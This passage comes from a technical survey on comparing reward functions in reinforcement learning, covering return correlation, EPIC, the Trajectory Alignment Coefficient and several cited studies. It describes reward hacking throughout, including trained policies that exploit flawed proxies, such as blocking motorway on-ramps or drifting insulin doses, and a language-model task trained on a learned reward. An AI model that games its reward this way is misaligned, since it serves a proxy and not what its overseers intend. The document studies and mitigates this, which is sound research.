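A policy trained on Mirage does about as badly as one trained on the worst AIRL reward, even though Mirage's distance from the true reward is almost as small as that of Preferences on random episodes and close to zero on expert episodes.

The mixed sample works best. The expert's actions often take the agent round the wall, and the random ones then lead it away from the goal, so some episodes pass near the mirage. On this sample, the two rewards that trained good policies have distances of at most 0.020, and the other three have distances of 0.166 or more. But a distance of 0.166 corresponds to a correlation of 0.945, so someone who saw that figure without the other rewards for comparison could easily accept Mirage.

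The distance can also be large for a good reward when it is computed on expert episodes. For Preferences, it rises from 0.025 on random episodes to 0.360 on expert episodes, although a policy trained on this reward does nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. This may be because the expert's episodes all have similar returns, so small errors in the learned reward account for more of the variation.

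The AIRL rewards also show why coverage matters. The generators, which trained alongside the rewards, earned −5.43 and −5.05 in the original maze, about as much as a policy trained on the true reward. Policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards earned −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards are reasonable on the transitions the generators take but fail on the different transitions a new policy takes. Someone who compared the rewards only on the generators' episodes might therefore have accepted both.

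EPIC has the same problem with Mirage. Its distance between Mirage and the true reward is 0.017 on random episodes, 0.00005 on expert episodes and 0.397 on the mixture. On random episodes, EPIC ranks Mirage closer to the true reward than any of the four learned rewards, whereas ERC ranks it third.

Gleave and colleagues reply that any black-box test, including training a policy and watching it, can only predict behaviour on the transitions it visits. This is true, but different tests visit different transitions. Training a policy on Mirage searches for transitions where Mirage gives high reward, and in this experiment that was enough to expose it. Random episodes reach such transitions only by chance. A comparison of returns would therefore benefit from including some episodes from a policy trained, even partly, on the learned reward.

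### Samples that never reach the goal

Gleave and colleagues also tried coverage distributions that they expected to work badly. Two of these produce the whole episodes that ERC needs. In "Jail", the agent acts at random but can't leave a square 0.09 units on each side, and the goal is 0.5 units away. In the other, the agent follows a bad policy to the corner opposite the goal.

| Reward function | ERC, Jail | ERC, bad policy | EPIC, Jail | EPIC, bad policy |
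|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.810 | 0.458 | 0.705 | 0.206 |
| Preferences | 0.374 | 0.333 | 0.463 | 0.349 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.753 | 0.545 | 0.713 | 0.710 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.430 | 0.754 | 0.558 | 0.669 |
| Mirage | below 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.00003 | 0.00005 |

On all three earlier samples, ERC ranks the four learned rewards in the same order, with Regression closest to the true reward, followed by Preferences, state-only AIRL and the other AIRL reward. Both new samples change this order. In Jail, Regression drops from first to last, although it trains a good policy. With the bad policy, Regression and Preferences swap places. ERC rates Mirage as nearly identical to the true reward in both cases, because the agent never gets near the mirage.

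Gleave and colleagues write that EPIC's ranking changed on only one of their four pathological distributions, while ERC's changed every time. But their figures show two changes for EPIC, because the two AIRL rewards also swap places under the bad policy. So both methods' rankings change on each of the two samples that both can use. EPIC still does better with the bad policy, since it leaves a wide gap between the two good learned rewards and the two AIRL ones, whereas the ERC distances for Regression and state-only AIRL are only 0.458 and 0.545.

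In these examples the problem is detectable in principle, because every distance except Mirage's is large. Someone who has a reward known to be good, such as a rescaled copy of the true reward with a little noise added, could include it in the comparison. If its distance from the true reward is large, the sample is probably the problem, though this check would not have caught Mirage.

### Transitions that can't happen yet

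Episodes recorded in an environment contain only transitions that are possible there. The rewards for impossible transitions therefore do not affect the distance, although they may affect optimal behaviour if the environment changes.

The earlier learned reward, which pays an extra 100 for a spin in cell 2, is at distance 0 from the true reward on the dry floor. When "always right" starts from cell 2 on the wet floor, every spin in cell 2 raises the learned return by up to 100 and delays the true reward. The correlation between the two returns is then about −0.71, and the distance is 0.92.

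So even a policy that never tries to exploit the error would expose it on the wet floor. But someone has to think of wet floors and have a way to sample them. With a simulator, one can run the same policy under several plausible transition rules and compute a distance for each. Separate distances seem better than a pooled one, because averaging might hide a failure that occurs under only one rule.

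Without a simulator, a researcher can still invent episodes. The definition of ERC allows any distribution over trajectories, and both reward functions can score a list of states and actions whether or not the environment could produce it. But an invented sample can easily contain events that will never happen. Gleave and colleagues warn that very broad distributions waste probability on impossible moves such as teleporting, and differences in the reward for teleporting would then affect the distance.

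Sometimes the current environment does contain the transitions that will matter later. Gleave and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid, where two reward functions, Path and Cliff, have the same optimal policy as long as every move succeeds. If the agent may slip, the best policy under Cliff takes a safer route with a penalty of 1, because the penalty for falling off the cliff is 4. Training a policy on the grid without slipping would not reveal the difference between the reward functions, but random episodes would, because an agent that moves at random sometimes steps off the cliff.

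No distance can show that a difference between two reward functions will matter in every new environment. Gleave and colleagues point out that if the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies have the same expected return, so the regret is zero for any pair of reward functions.

### Rewards that must rank some policies oppositely

Suppose a learned reward is only a rough copy of the true one. It would be reassuring to know that improving a policy under the copy at least never makes it worse under the original. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

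J_A(π) < J_A(π′) and J_B(π) > J_B(π′).

If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable. The definition allows ties, so two policies may have equal expected return under one reward function but not under the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and earns a separate reward for each room. If it cleans a fixed set of rooms, it has eight possible policies. The last column below gives the ERC distance when all eight are equally common in the sample:

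| True rewards | Proxy rewards | Hackable? | ERC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | 0.30 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | 0.46 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | 0.13 |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | 0.22 |

In the last row, the true reward is higher for cleaning the kitchen alone (3) than for cleaning the attic and bedroom (2.5), but the proxy reward is higher for the attic and bedroom. This pair is hackable, yet its ERC distance is smaller than that of the unhackable pair in the first row, so no threshold on the distance separates hackable pairs from unhackable ones. The same pair also shows that a hackable proxy can be harmless if training succeeds, because cleaning all three rooms is optimal under both rewards.

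Unhackable pairs become much rarer once policies can act at random. In the first row, compare a robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time with one that cleans only the attic. The first robot gets a higher true reward (1.5 versus 1) but a lower proxy reward (0.5 versus 1). Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all randomised policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they order the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same expected return.

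This happens because expected return is the sum of the discounted frequencies with which the policy takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. If two such sums both vary between policies but order the policies differently, some small change in these frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other, and a randomised policy can make that change. The problem remains even among policies that already do well under the proxy.

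For ERC, this means that even when the distance is tiny but positive, the two rewards usually rank at least one pair of policies in strictly opposite order. The exceptions are distances that come only from shaping or from chance rewards that average out, and cases where one reward gives every policy the same expected return. But the loss from choosing the wrong policy of the pair may be tiny, and the theorem doesn't quantify it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative and suggest looking for weaker conditions, such as safety under limited optimisation.

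### Limiting how far the policy moves

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a weaker condition, requiring only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r on the behaviour of a base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy gives a lower true return than the base policy gets.

One of their tasks is traffic control, where a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate well while everyone drives normally. But a policy trained on the proxy blocks the on-ramps, so that cars on the motorway go fast while those on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so their behaviour gives little evidence of how well average speed tracks commuting time when the ramps are blocked.

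Unlike ERC, their correlation uses the rewards for single state–action pairs instead of episode returns. It weights each pair by the discounted time the base policy spends on it, which they call the occupancy measure, μ. As a result, potential shaping can change r even when every episode starts in the same state.

To measure how far a new policy π moves from the base policy π₀, they use the χ² divergence, the average of μ_π/μ₀ − 1 over the pairs that π visits. It is 0 if the two policies spend their time in the same way. If π₀ chooses equally between four actions in a one-step task and π always takes the same one, it is 4 − 1 = 3. For a true reward R_A and a proxy R_B, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

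(J_A(π) − J_A(π₀))/σ_A ≥ (1/r) · [(J_B(π) − J_B(π₀))/σ_B − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Here J is the expected return multiplied by 1 − γ, which makes it an average reward per step, and the standard deviations are under the base policy. The policy π may use only state–action pairs that π₀ also uses. The inequality implies that the true return improves if the gain on the proxy is larger than a penalty for moving away from the base policy, and this penalty is smaller when the correlation is higher.

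The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as the proof of the triangle inequality did. It also works with whole episodes in place of state–action pairs, which gives a version for ERC. When the ERC distance D is small, √(1 − ρ²) is very nearly 2D, so the penalty is about 2D√χ².

In the rare-episode example with h = 2 and p = 0.0001, let π₀ be the policy that produced the sample. Switching to the rare episode gains 2 standard deviations under R_B, but √χ² is about 100, so the penalty is also 2 and the guaranteed improvement is 0. The true improvement is also 0, because both the sampled episodes and the rare one have an average true return of 0. A policy that picks only episodes with a return of 1 doubles their probability, so χ² is about 1 and the penalty is 0.02. The guarantee is an improvement of at least 0.98, and the true improvement is 1. An agent that maximises the gain minus the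 penalty would choose this policy over the rare episode.

The example also shows that the definition of reward hacking leaves out some policies that are far from optimal. An agent that always picks the rare episode does no worse than the base policy, so it doesn't count as reward hacking, but it falls short of the best policy by half the range.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five tasks. Besides traffic control, these were choosing lockdown measures in a simulated pandemic, giving insulin to simulated diabetes patients, training a language model on a learned reward, and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. In the language-model task, a larger reward model served as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with traffic and insulin in thousands:

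| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on action probabilities (KL) | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

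Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than the base policy. With the occupancy penalty, policies beat the base policy in all five tasks, although in the pandemic task they achieved only a small part of the possible gain. These results use the best penalty strength that Laidlaw and colleagues tried. Choosing it requires access to the true reward, so a user who has only the proxy would probably get somewhat worse results.

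The penalty in the KL column is the kind commonly used in language-model training. It compares action probabilities in each state and ignores which states the policy reaches. In the insulin task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time has nearly the same action probabilities as the base policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement. When a language model gives a single response, the whole response counts as one action, so there is no such drift and the two ways of comparing policies give the same result.

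The occupancy penalty also has limits. For any r strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task where some policy improves both rewards but the right-hand side of the inequality is never positive. The guarantee then provides no reason to change the base policy. The guarantee also does not cover useful behaviour that the base policy never shows. But if the base policy is close to optimal, a new policy with a positive guaranteed improvement is at least as close.

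Another approach is to change the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under the conditions of its main theorem, that a policy optimal for the repaired reward has at least as high a true return as the reference policy. The repaired reward is therefore not hackable under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which the paper adopts. As with the occupancy penalty, the guarantee is relative to a reference policy, so the optimal policy for the repaired reward can still have large regret if the reference is mediocre.

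## Return correlation as a check on learned and hand-written rewards

Constructed examples show that a return correlation can mislead, but not how often it does in practice. Most of the evidence on how often comes from studies of other subjects in which researchers incidentally computed a correlation and also trained policies. They correlated different quantities over different episodes, so their coefficients aren't directly comparable.

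### Rewards learned from poor demonstrations

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, wanted to train simulated robots that outperform their demonstrators. Their method, SSRR, first learns a rough reward function and a policy from the demonstrations with AIRL. It then replaces a growing share of the policy's actions with random ones, scores the resulting episodes with the rough reward, and fits an S-shaped curve relating the score to the share of random actions. Finally, it trains a new reward function whose episode totals follow the curve.

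Chen and colleagues compared SSRR with D-REX, an earlier method that also adds noise but learns only from the order of the episodes. They proved that, given three episodes with different amounts of noise, D-REX's training objective puts the middle return halfway between the other two. If noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% give true returns of 100, 99 and 0, D-REX learns returns in the proportions 1, 0.5 and 0. These are in the right order, but their Pearson correlation with the true returns is only 0.87.

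They correlated the true and learned rewards on noisy episodes used in training and on unseen ones, and their plot for HalfCheetah shows one point per episode. The correlations below are averages over five runs:

| Task | Correlation, SSRR | Correlation, D-REX | Average return of demonstrations | Policy return, SSRR | Policy return, D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.941 | 0.845 | 1,085 | 2,853 | 1,619 |
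| Hopper | 0.940 | −0.023 | 1,130 | 3,298 | 1,574 |
| Ant | 0.970 | 0.621 | 1,157 | 3,944 | 2,185 |

In each task, training on the reward with the higher correlation produced the better policy. This is encouraging, but there were only three comparisons, all between the same two methods. Chen and colleagues also trained each policy on whichever of the five learned rewards correlated best with the true one, which requires access to the true reward.

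The Hopper row is hard to interpret. D-REX's correlation there was −0.023 with its usual noisy episodes but 0.797 with episodes generated from an AIRL policy, and the paper doesn't make clear which version was used to train the policy. If it was the usual version, a reward almost uncorrelated with the true return still produced a policy that beat the demonstrations.

The coefficients also depend on the wide range of skill in the sample. Suppose two episodes from a poor policy have true returns of 0 and 1 and learned returns of 1 and 0, while two from a good policy have true returns of 10 and 11 and learned returns of 11 and 10. The correlation over all four is 0.98, although the learned reward puts each policy's two episodes in the wrong order. Noise levels ranging from none to total produce the same kind of spread. This may partly explain why a correlation of 0.941 accompanied a good policy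 in HalfCheetah, while Mirage, with 0.945 on the mixed sample in PointMaze, trained a bad one.

In a follow-up paper, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) acknowledged that the harm done by random noise depends on whether it occurs at a critical moment, and that noise may not produce the full range of bad behaviour. They tried more systematic ways of degrading a policy, and the rewards they learned correlated with the true reward about as well as before or better.

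Chen and colleagues tested SSRR on a real robot that learned a topspin stroke in table tennis. The task had no true reward, so they measured the ball's speed and spin instead. The SSRR policy returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations did. However, the learned reward also gave strokes from the AIRL policy a higher average score than the demonstrations (73.7 against 61.8), although the AIRL policy's balls were slightly slower and the difference in spin wasn't significant. With five strokes in each group this may mean little, but a correlation with ball speed or spin could reveal this sort of discrepancy.

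### Positive correlations and bad policies

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, asked whether a positive correlation protects against reward hacking. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four environments: traffic control, a simulated pandemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies weighted the right considerations incorrectly, some measured a related quantity instead, and one covered only part of the road network. They trained policies of different sizes on each proxy. With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned less true reward.

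The correlations come from two policies, one from the first 1% of training and one from the point where the proxy reward was highest, with 30 episodes per coefficient. The correlation was usually lower for the later policy but still high, and reward hacking occurred anyway. The extreme values were more informative, since pairs with a very high correlation showed no reward hacking and the pair with a negative correlation showed the most.

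Pan and colleagues give the coefficients only in plots and don't say whether each point is an episode or a step. If each point is an episode, a correlation of 0.8 from 30 points would have a wide 95% confidence interval, roughly 0.62 to 0.90.

The same pair of rewards gave good or bad results depending on the agent. This was the main problem, and a larger sample wouldn't have solved it. When the reward in the traffic task was average speed instead of commuting time, small networks learned to let cars merge onto the motorway with little disruption, but networks above a certain size stopped the merging cars altogether. A single correlation between the two rewards, computed on a fixed set of episodes, can't predict both outcomes.

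That traffic task also shows how much the sampling policy matters. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation there, but Laidlaw and colleagues later found a clearly positive one between average speed and their true reward, the negative of total commuting time, when the cars followed a standard model of human driving. The comparisons aren't identical, since Pan and colleagues' true reward also penalised acceleration and Laidlaw and colleagues correlated rewards at single steps. Even so, either result alone would give a reader the wrong idea of how the proxy and the true reward are related in general.

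Laidlaw and colleagues plotted the rewards again after training on the proxy. In all five of their tasks, the correlation seen under the base policy no longer held. In their language-model task, each episode is one complete response, so the correlation there is between episode scores.

These researchers could measure the correlation because they had built the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a setting from Laidlaw and colleagues in which the true reward is hidden and the correlation is assumed. Most people who deploy a learned reward are in the same position.

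### When the reference is another imperfect reward

A correlation with a human-written reward is easier to compute, but a low one isn't necessarily bad. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write reward functions as code. In each round, GPT-4 wrote 16 candidates, and the system trained a policy on each one that ran. The system picked the best candidate using a fitness function, such as the distance a simulated robot runs, and GPT-4 revised it using training statistics. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

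Ma and colleagues correlated the generated rewards with the human-written ones on the nine tasks from one of their two benchmarks, and plotted the coefficients against policy performance. Most generated rewards correlated only weakly with the human reward but trained better policies. A few correlated negatively and trained much better policies. The correlations were lower on harder tasks, perhaps because human rewards for those tasks are further from optimal.

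It is unclear from the main text whether each coefficient was computed over steps or episodes. Either way, shaping could cause part of the disagreement, since both the human and the generated rewards contain terms that guide training. Correlating each candidate's episode returns with the fitness function would be a better check, because the reward is supposed to improve fitness.

The fitness function is itself a stand-in for what people want. Ma and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid to run using written human feedback in place of the automatic statistics. It ran somewhat slower than the humanoid with the best fitness, but most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred it.

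*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes a much stronger claim for correlation, arguing that the quality of the optimal policy depends entirely on how well its reward correlates with the true reward. Its reward comes from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description. The true reward is 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere, and the paper correlates the two over single states.

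A small example shows that this can't be right in general. Suppose five of ten equally common states are goals. The first reward gives 2 to each goal state, 3 to one other state and 0 to the rest. The second gives 3 to four of the goal states, 0 to the fifth and 1 to each non-goal state. Both have a correlation of 0.64 with the true reward. But if the agent can go to any state and stay there, the first reward leads it to a non-goal state, while the second leads it to a goal.

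### Rankings in place of a true reward

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, or TAC, doesn't need a true reward. A person ranks some episodes, or at least some pairs of them, and one checks how well the returns of a proposed reward function agree. Muslimani and colleagues use Kendall's tau-b, a standard rank correlation:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank oppositely. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and Y₀ is the number that only the person ties. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1. If the person ties none of six pairs, and a reward gets three right and ties the other three, the coefficient is 3/√(6 × 3), or about 0.71. If the reward gets the other three wrong instead of tying them, the coefficient is 0. A reward that ties every pair gives 0/0, as a constant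 return does in ERC.

The items in the ranking can also be distributions over episodes, as in Muslimani and colleagues' example with a car. A safe drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The reward agrees with their preferences on five of the six pairs of items, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

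The coefficient would have been 1 with only the three certain outcomes. Only the risky policy shows that the penalty for crashing is too small, and any crash return below −90 would fix the ranking. Including such gambles therefore recovers some of the information about the size of returns that a ranking of single episodes leaves out.

Multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant to every step doesn't change the coefficient in an endless task. Neither does potential shaping, as long as the two items in each pair have the same start-state distribution. As with ERC, recordings that stop early are an exception. Muslimani and colleagues' test episodes stopped after 200 steps. With the discount factor of 0.99 they used in training, about 13% of the last state's potential would remain in the return, which could reverse the order of a close pair.

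### Two studies with practitioners

To find out whether the coefficient helps people choose rewards, Muslimani and colleagues recruited 11 reinforcement learning practitioners. The task, Hungry-Thirsty, takes place on a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as much time as possible not hungry, but it can't eat while it is thirsty. Participants saw a ranking of 12 episodes, supposedly from an expert, and repeatedly chose between two reward functions. Everyone worked under three conditions:

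| Information shown | Share of choices that trained the better policy | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 0.65 | 3.19 |
| With the coefficient | 0.93 | 1.96 |
| With the coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 0.95 | 1.83 |

The improvements in both columns were statistically significant. Participants also took about half as long with the coefficient alone, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and the comparison does not count the time an expert would need to rank the episodes.

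The choices were fairly easy, however. In 11 of the 12 pairs of reward functions, policies trained on the worse one averaged fewer than 2 steps without hunger, compared with about 30 to 52 for the better one. The study shows that TAC can help people avoid a reward function that fails almost completely, but it does not show that TAC can help them choose between two decent ones. The ranking also came from the task's own score rather than a person, so it had none of the inconsistencies of human judgement.

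Twelve episodes were enough for a rough estimate of the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues computed it for 54 reward functions on small sets of episodes and on a set of 1,200. The average rank correlation between the small-set and large-set results was 0.83 with 12 episodes, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100. They chose the 12 for variety, taking four each from partly trained agents with low, medium and high scores.

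Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked another 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. All participants could see the returns that their current weights gave to both clips in each pair, and six also saw the TAC.

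The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward. Those agents landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the coefficient and 20% in the group without it, a difference that was just significant (p = 0.042). The 20% figure has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which in a group of five means that one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. If one more person's reward had worked as well, the group's average would have doubled.

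Participants still adjusted their weights more than 40 times on average, so the researchers also trained reward functions to maximise the coefficient directly. Counting pairs gives no gradient to follow, so their version, Soft-TAC, replaces each count with tanh(α(g₁ − g₂)), where g₁ and g₂ are the returns of the preferred and the rejected episode. This is close to 1 when the reward clearly agrees with the person and close to −1 when it clearly disagrees. They compared it with cross-entropy, the usual loss for learning from preferences:

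| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Default reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher, return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time in seconds | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |

The difference between the two losses was statistically significant only in Gran Turismo, a racing game. There the researchers learned a single weight, the reward for progress along the track. With cross-entropy, pairs that the reward could not fit continued to have a strong influence, and the weight settled at 0.5. Soft-TAC gives a pair little influence once its error is large, and the weight reached 7.0.

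In the other three tasks, rewards trained to agree with people's preferences did much worse than the default. In the limit of large α and with error-free preferences, a reward minimises the Soft-TAC loss exactly when it ranks every pair in the data correctly. But many reward functions can do that, and they may rank episodes outside the data differently, including those a newly trained policy produces.

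### What to sample and what to report

The simplest precaution is to give every episode the same start state, as Muslimani and colleagues did for the 12 episodes in their ranking. If the start state has to vary, one can subtract the mean return for each start state before computing the correlation, or compare only pairs of episodes that share a start state.

The episodes should come from several policies, including some partly trained on different rewards. But mixing good and bad policies can raise the correlation by itself, as in the four-episode example, so the coefficient is worth computing for each policy separately as well as for the whole sample. The coefficients for the best policies probably matter most, because training depends on differences in return between episodes like theirs.

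A scatter plot with a different colour for each source makes such a pattern easy to see. Chen and colleagues' HalfCheetah plot uses separate colours for demonstrations, training episodes and unseen episodes. A scatter plot also shows whether a few extreme returns produce most of the correlation.

Anyone who publishes a correlation coefficient should say whether each point is an episode, a fragment or a single step. The main accounts of two of the studies above omit this. Readers also need to know which policies produced the episodes and in what proportions, how the episodes start and end, the discount factor, the number of episodes, and the coefficient's confidence interval. Readers could not interpret the opposite signs in the traffic task without knowing the sampling policies.

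Checking a reward still requires training a policy on it and measuring what the policy achieves. Pan and colleagues' results suggest trying more than one network size and training length, since a small agent may never find a flaw that a larger one exploits. The correlation can then be recalculated with the new policy's episodes added to the sample. If there is no true reward to score them, a person can rank them alongside the old ones, and a fall in the TAC would suggest that the policy has found behaviour the reward overrates.

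## Methods that remove shaping before they correlate

Potential shaping changes a return through the start state and, if the recording stops early, through the last state too. EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) avoids both effects by canonicalising each reward function, which means replacing it with a standard version that is the same for every shaped copy. It then correlates these standard versions over single transitions instead of correlating returns.

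### Cancelling the potential term by term

Gleave and colleagues start by choosing a distribution over states and another over actions. They draw two states, S and S′, and an action, A, all independently. The canonical version of a reward function R is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The expectation averages over the random draws while the transition from s to s′ stays fixed. The brackets contain the average reward for leaving s′, the average reward for leaving s, and the average reward over all moves.

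Now shape R with a potential Φ, and write Φ̄ for the average potential of a random state. Each term of the formula changes as follows:

| Term | What shaping adds to it |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| E[γR(s′, A, S′)] | γ²Φ̄ − γΦ(s′) |
| −E[R(s, A, S′)] | Φ(s) − γΦ̄ |
| −E[γR(S, A, S′)] | γΦ̄ − γ²Φ̄ |

The right-hand column adds up to zero. The average reward for leaving s′ cancels Φ(s′), the average reward for leaving s cancels Φ(s), and the last term cancels the averages that remain. This works only if S and S′ come from the same distribution, because otherwise they would have different average potentials.

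As an example, take two equally likely states, X and Y, with γ = 0.9 and rewards that don't depend on the action. R gives 1 for moving from X to Y and 0 for everything else. Shape it with a potential of 10 at X and 0 at Y:

| Move | R | Shaped R | Canonical R | Canonical shaped R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | −1 | −0.275 | −0.275 |
| X to Y | 1 | −9 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Y to X | 0 | 9 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
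| Y to Y | 0 | 0 | −0.225 | −0.225 |

Under the shaped reward, the average reward is 4.5 for leaving Y, −5 for leaving X and −0.25 overall. The canonical value of the move from X to Y is therefore −9 + 0.9 × 4.5 + 5 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.275. Canonicalisation makes the two rewards identical, although beforehand they have a correlation of −0.79 over the four moves and a Pearson distance of 0.95.

Canonicalisation is itself a kind of potential shaping, so the canonical reward ranks policies exactly as R does. The potential is the average reward for leaving a state, plus a constant.

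The EPIC distance is the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards over transitions from a coverage distribution 𝒟. Positive scaling doesn't change Pearson correlation, so any two rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling get distance 0, regardless of where episodes start. This is how EPIC avoided ERC's false alarm in PointMass.

A drawback of EPIC is that it has to query the reward function on unrecorded transitions, because it averages the reward over many random actions and next states for each sampled transition. The quick version in the PointMass timings used 4,096 transitions and 4,096 random draws for each, for a total of 16.7 million queries.

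One wrong reward value can also affect the canonical value of many other transitions, because it enters their averages. Gleave and colleagues work out how large this effect can be. With 100 equally likely states and four equally likely actions, an error of 1 on a single transition changes the correction term elsewhere by at most about 0.0025. The effect can be much larger if the distribution concentrates on a few states, so they recommend broad distributions.

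In PointMaze, EPIC distances for the four learned rewards varied less between samples than ERC distances did. Each learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward varied by less than a factor of two across the random, expert and mixed samples. For the reward learned from preferences, the ERC distance varied by a factor of 18. On the mixed sample, though, both distances tracked regret closely while the reward models were training.

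### A regret bound that counts transitions

The ERC regret bound depends on how much more likely an optimal policy makes any *episode* than the sample does. Gleave and colleagues' bound for EPIC uses transitions instead. Let π_A and π_B be optimal for R_A and R_B, and suppose that, at every time step, neither policy makes any transition more than K times as likely as 𝒟 does. For finitely many states and actions,

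J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_B) ≤ 16K‖R_A‖₂ · D_EPIC(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ),

where ‖R_A‖₂ is the square root of the average squared reward. The proof goes as follows:

1. Divide each canonical reward by its own norm. The EPIC distance D is then half the root mean square gap between the results, so the average absolute gap is at most 2D.
2. At each time step, the average gap under π_A or π_B is at most K times as large, or 2KD. Summing the discounted steps gives 2KD/(1 − γ), so neither policy's return can differ by more than this between the two scaled rewards.
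3. Switching from π_A to π_B can't lower the return under R_B. The regret under the scaled R_A is therefore at most twice the difference in step 2, or 4KD/(1 − γ).
4. Undo the scaling. The canonical reward's norm is at most 4‖R_A‖₂, because the formula for it has four terms, and this turns the 4 into 16.

Step 1 holds only if the canonical rewards average to zero over 𝒟. They do if 𝒟 draws s, a and s′ independently from the same distributions as the canonicalisation, but not in general if the transitions come from recorded episodes. Skalse and colleagues note in the STARC paper that using separate distributions breaks some of EPIC's theoretical results.

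A small change avoids this problem. Subtract each canonical reward's mean over 𝒟 and divide by its standard deviation, as in the proof for ERC, and bound the squared gap at each step instead of the absolute gap. The result is

J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_B) ≤ 4σ√K · D_EPIC(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the canonical R_A over 𝒟. This holds for any coverage distribution with a finite K.

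Counting transitions can make √K much smaller than it is for ERC. For the earlier agent, which chooses among four actions at each of 20 steps, √K for ERC was about a million and doubled with every extra step. If that agent moves on a ten-by-ten grid and 𝒟 is uniform over all combinations of state, action and next state, there are 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 combinations, so √K is at most 200 however long the episode lasts.

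This depends on the states recurring. If the state records everything the agent has done so far, the number of states and K both grow with the length of the episode. The bound is still loose. With γ = 0.99, it is 4 × 200 × 100 = 80,000 times σ times the distance, so guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1σ would require a distance of about a millionth.

In continuous spaces, an optimal policy's path may have probability zero under 𝒟, and the rewards along it could then change without affecting the distance. Gleave and colleagues therefore assume that rewards in these spaces change no faster than a fixed rate between nearby transitions. Their bound for these spaces replaces K with a measure of how far the policy's transitions lie from the sampled ones.

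### Differences that matter only after a change

The gridworld rewards Path and Cliff have the same optimal policy when moves never slip, but not when they can. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. EPIC detects the difference because it also compares moves that no optimal policy makes. On the same grid, it gives a distance of 0 between a sparse reward and a dense one, because they differ only by scaling and shaping, even though their reward tables look quite different.

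ERC could also detect that difference on random episodes, but EPIC also scores moves that the current environment rules out. In the corridor, the learned reward wrongly gives 100 for a spin in cell 2. ERC misses this error on a dry floor, where spins cannot happen. EPIC includes the spin among the 32 combinations it scores, so the distance is about 0.76 if EPIC draws states and actions uniformly and independently and the true reward gives 1 for any move into the goal from another cell.

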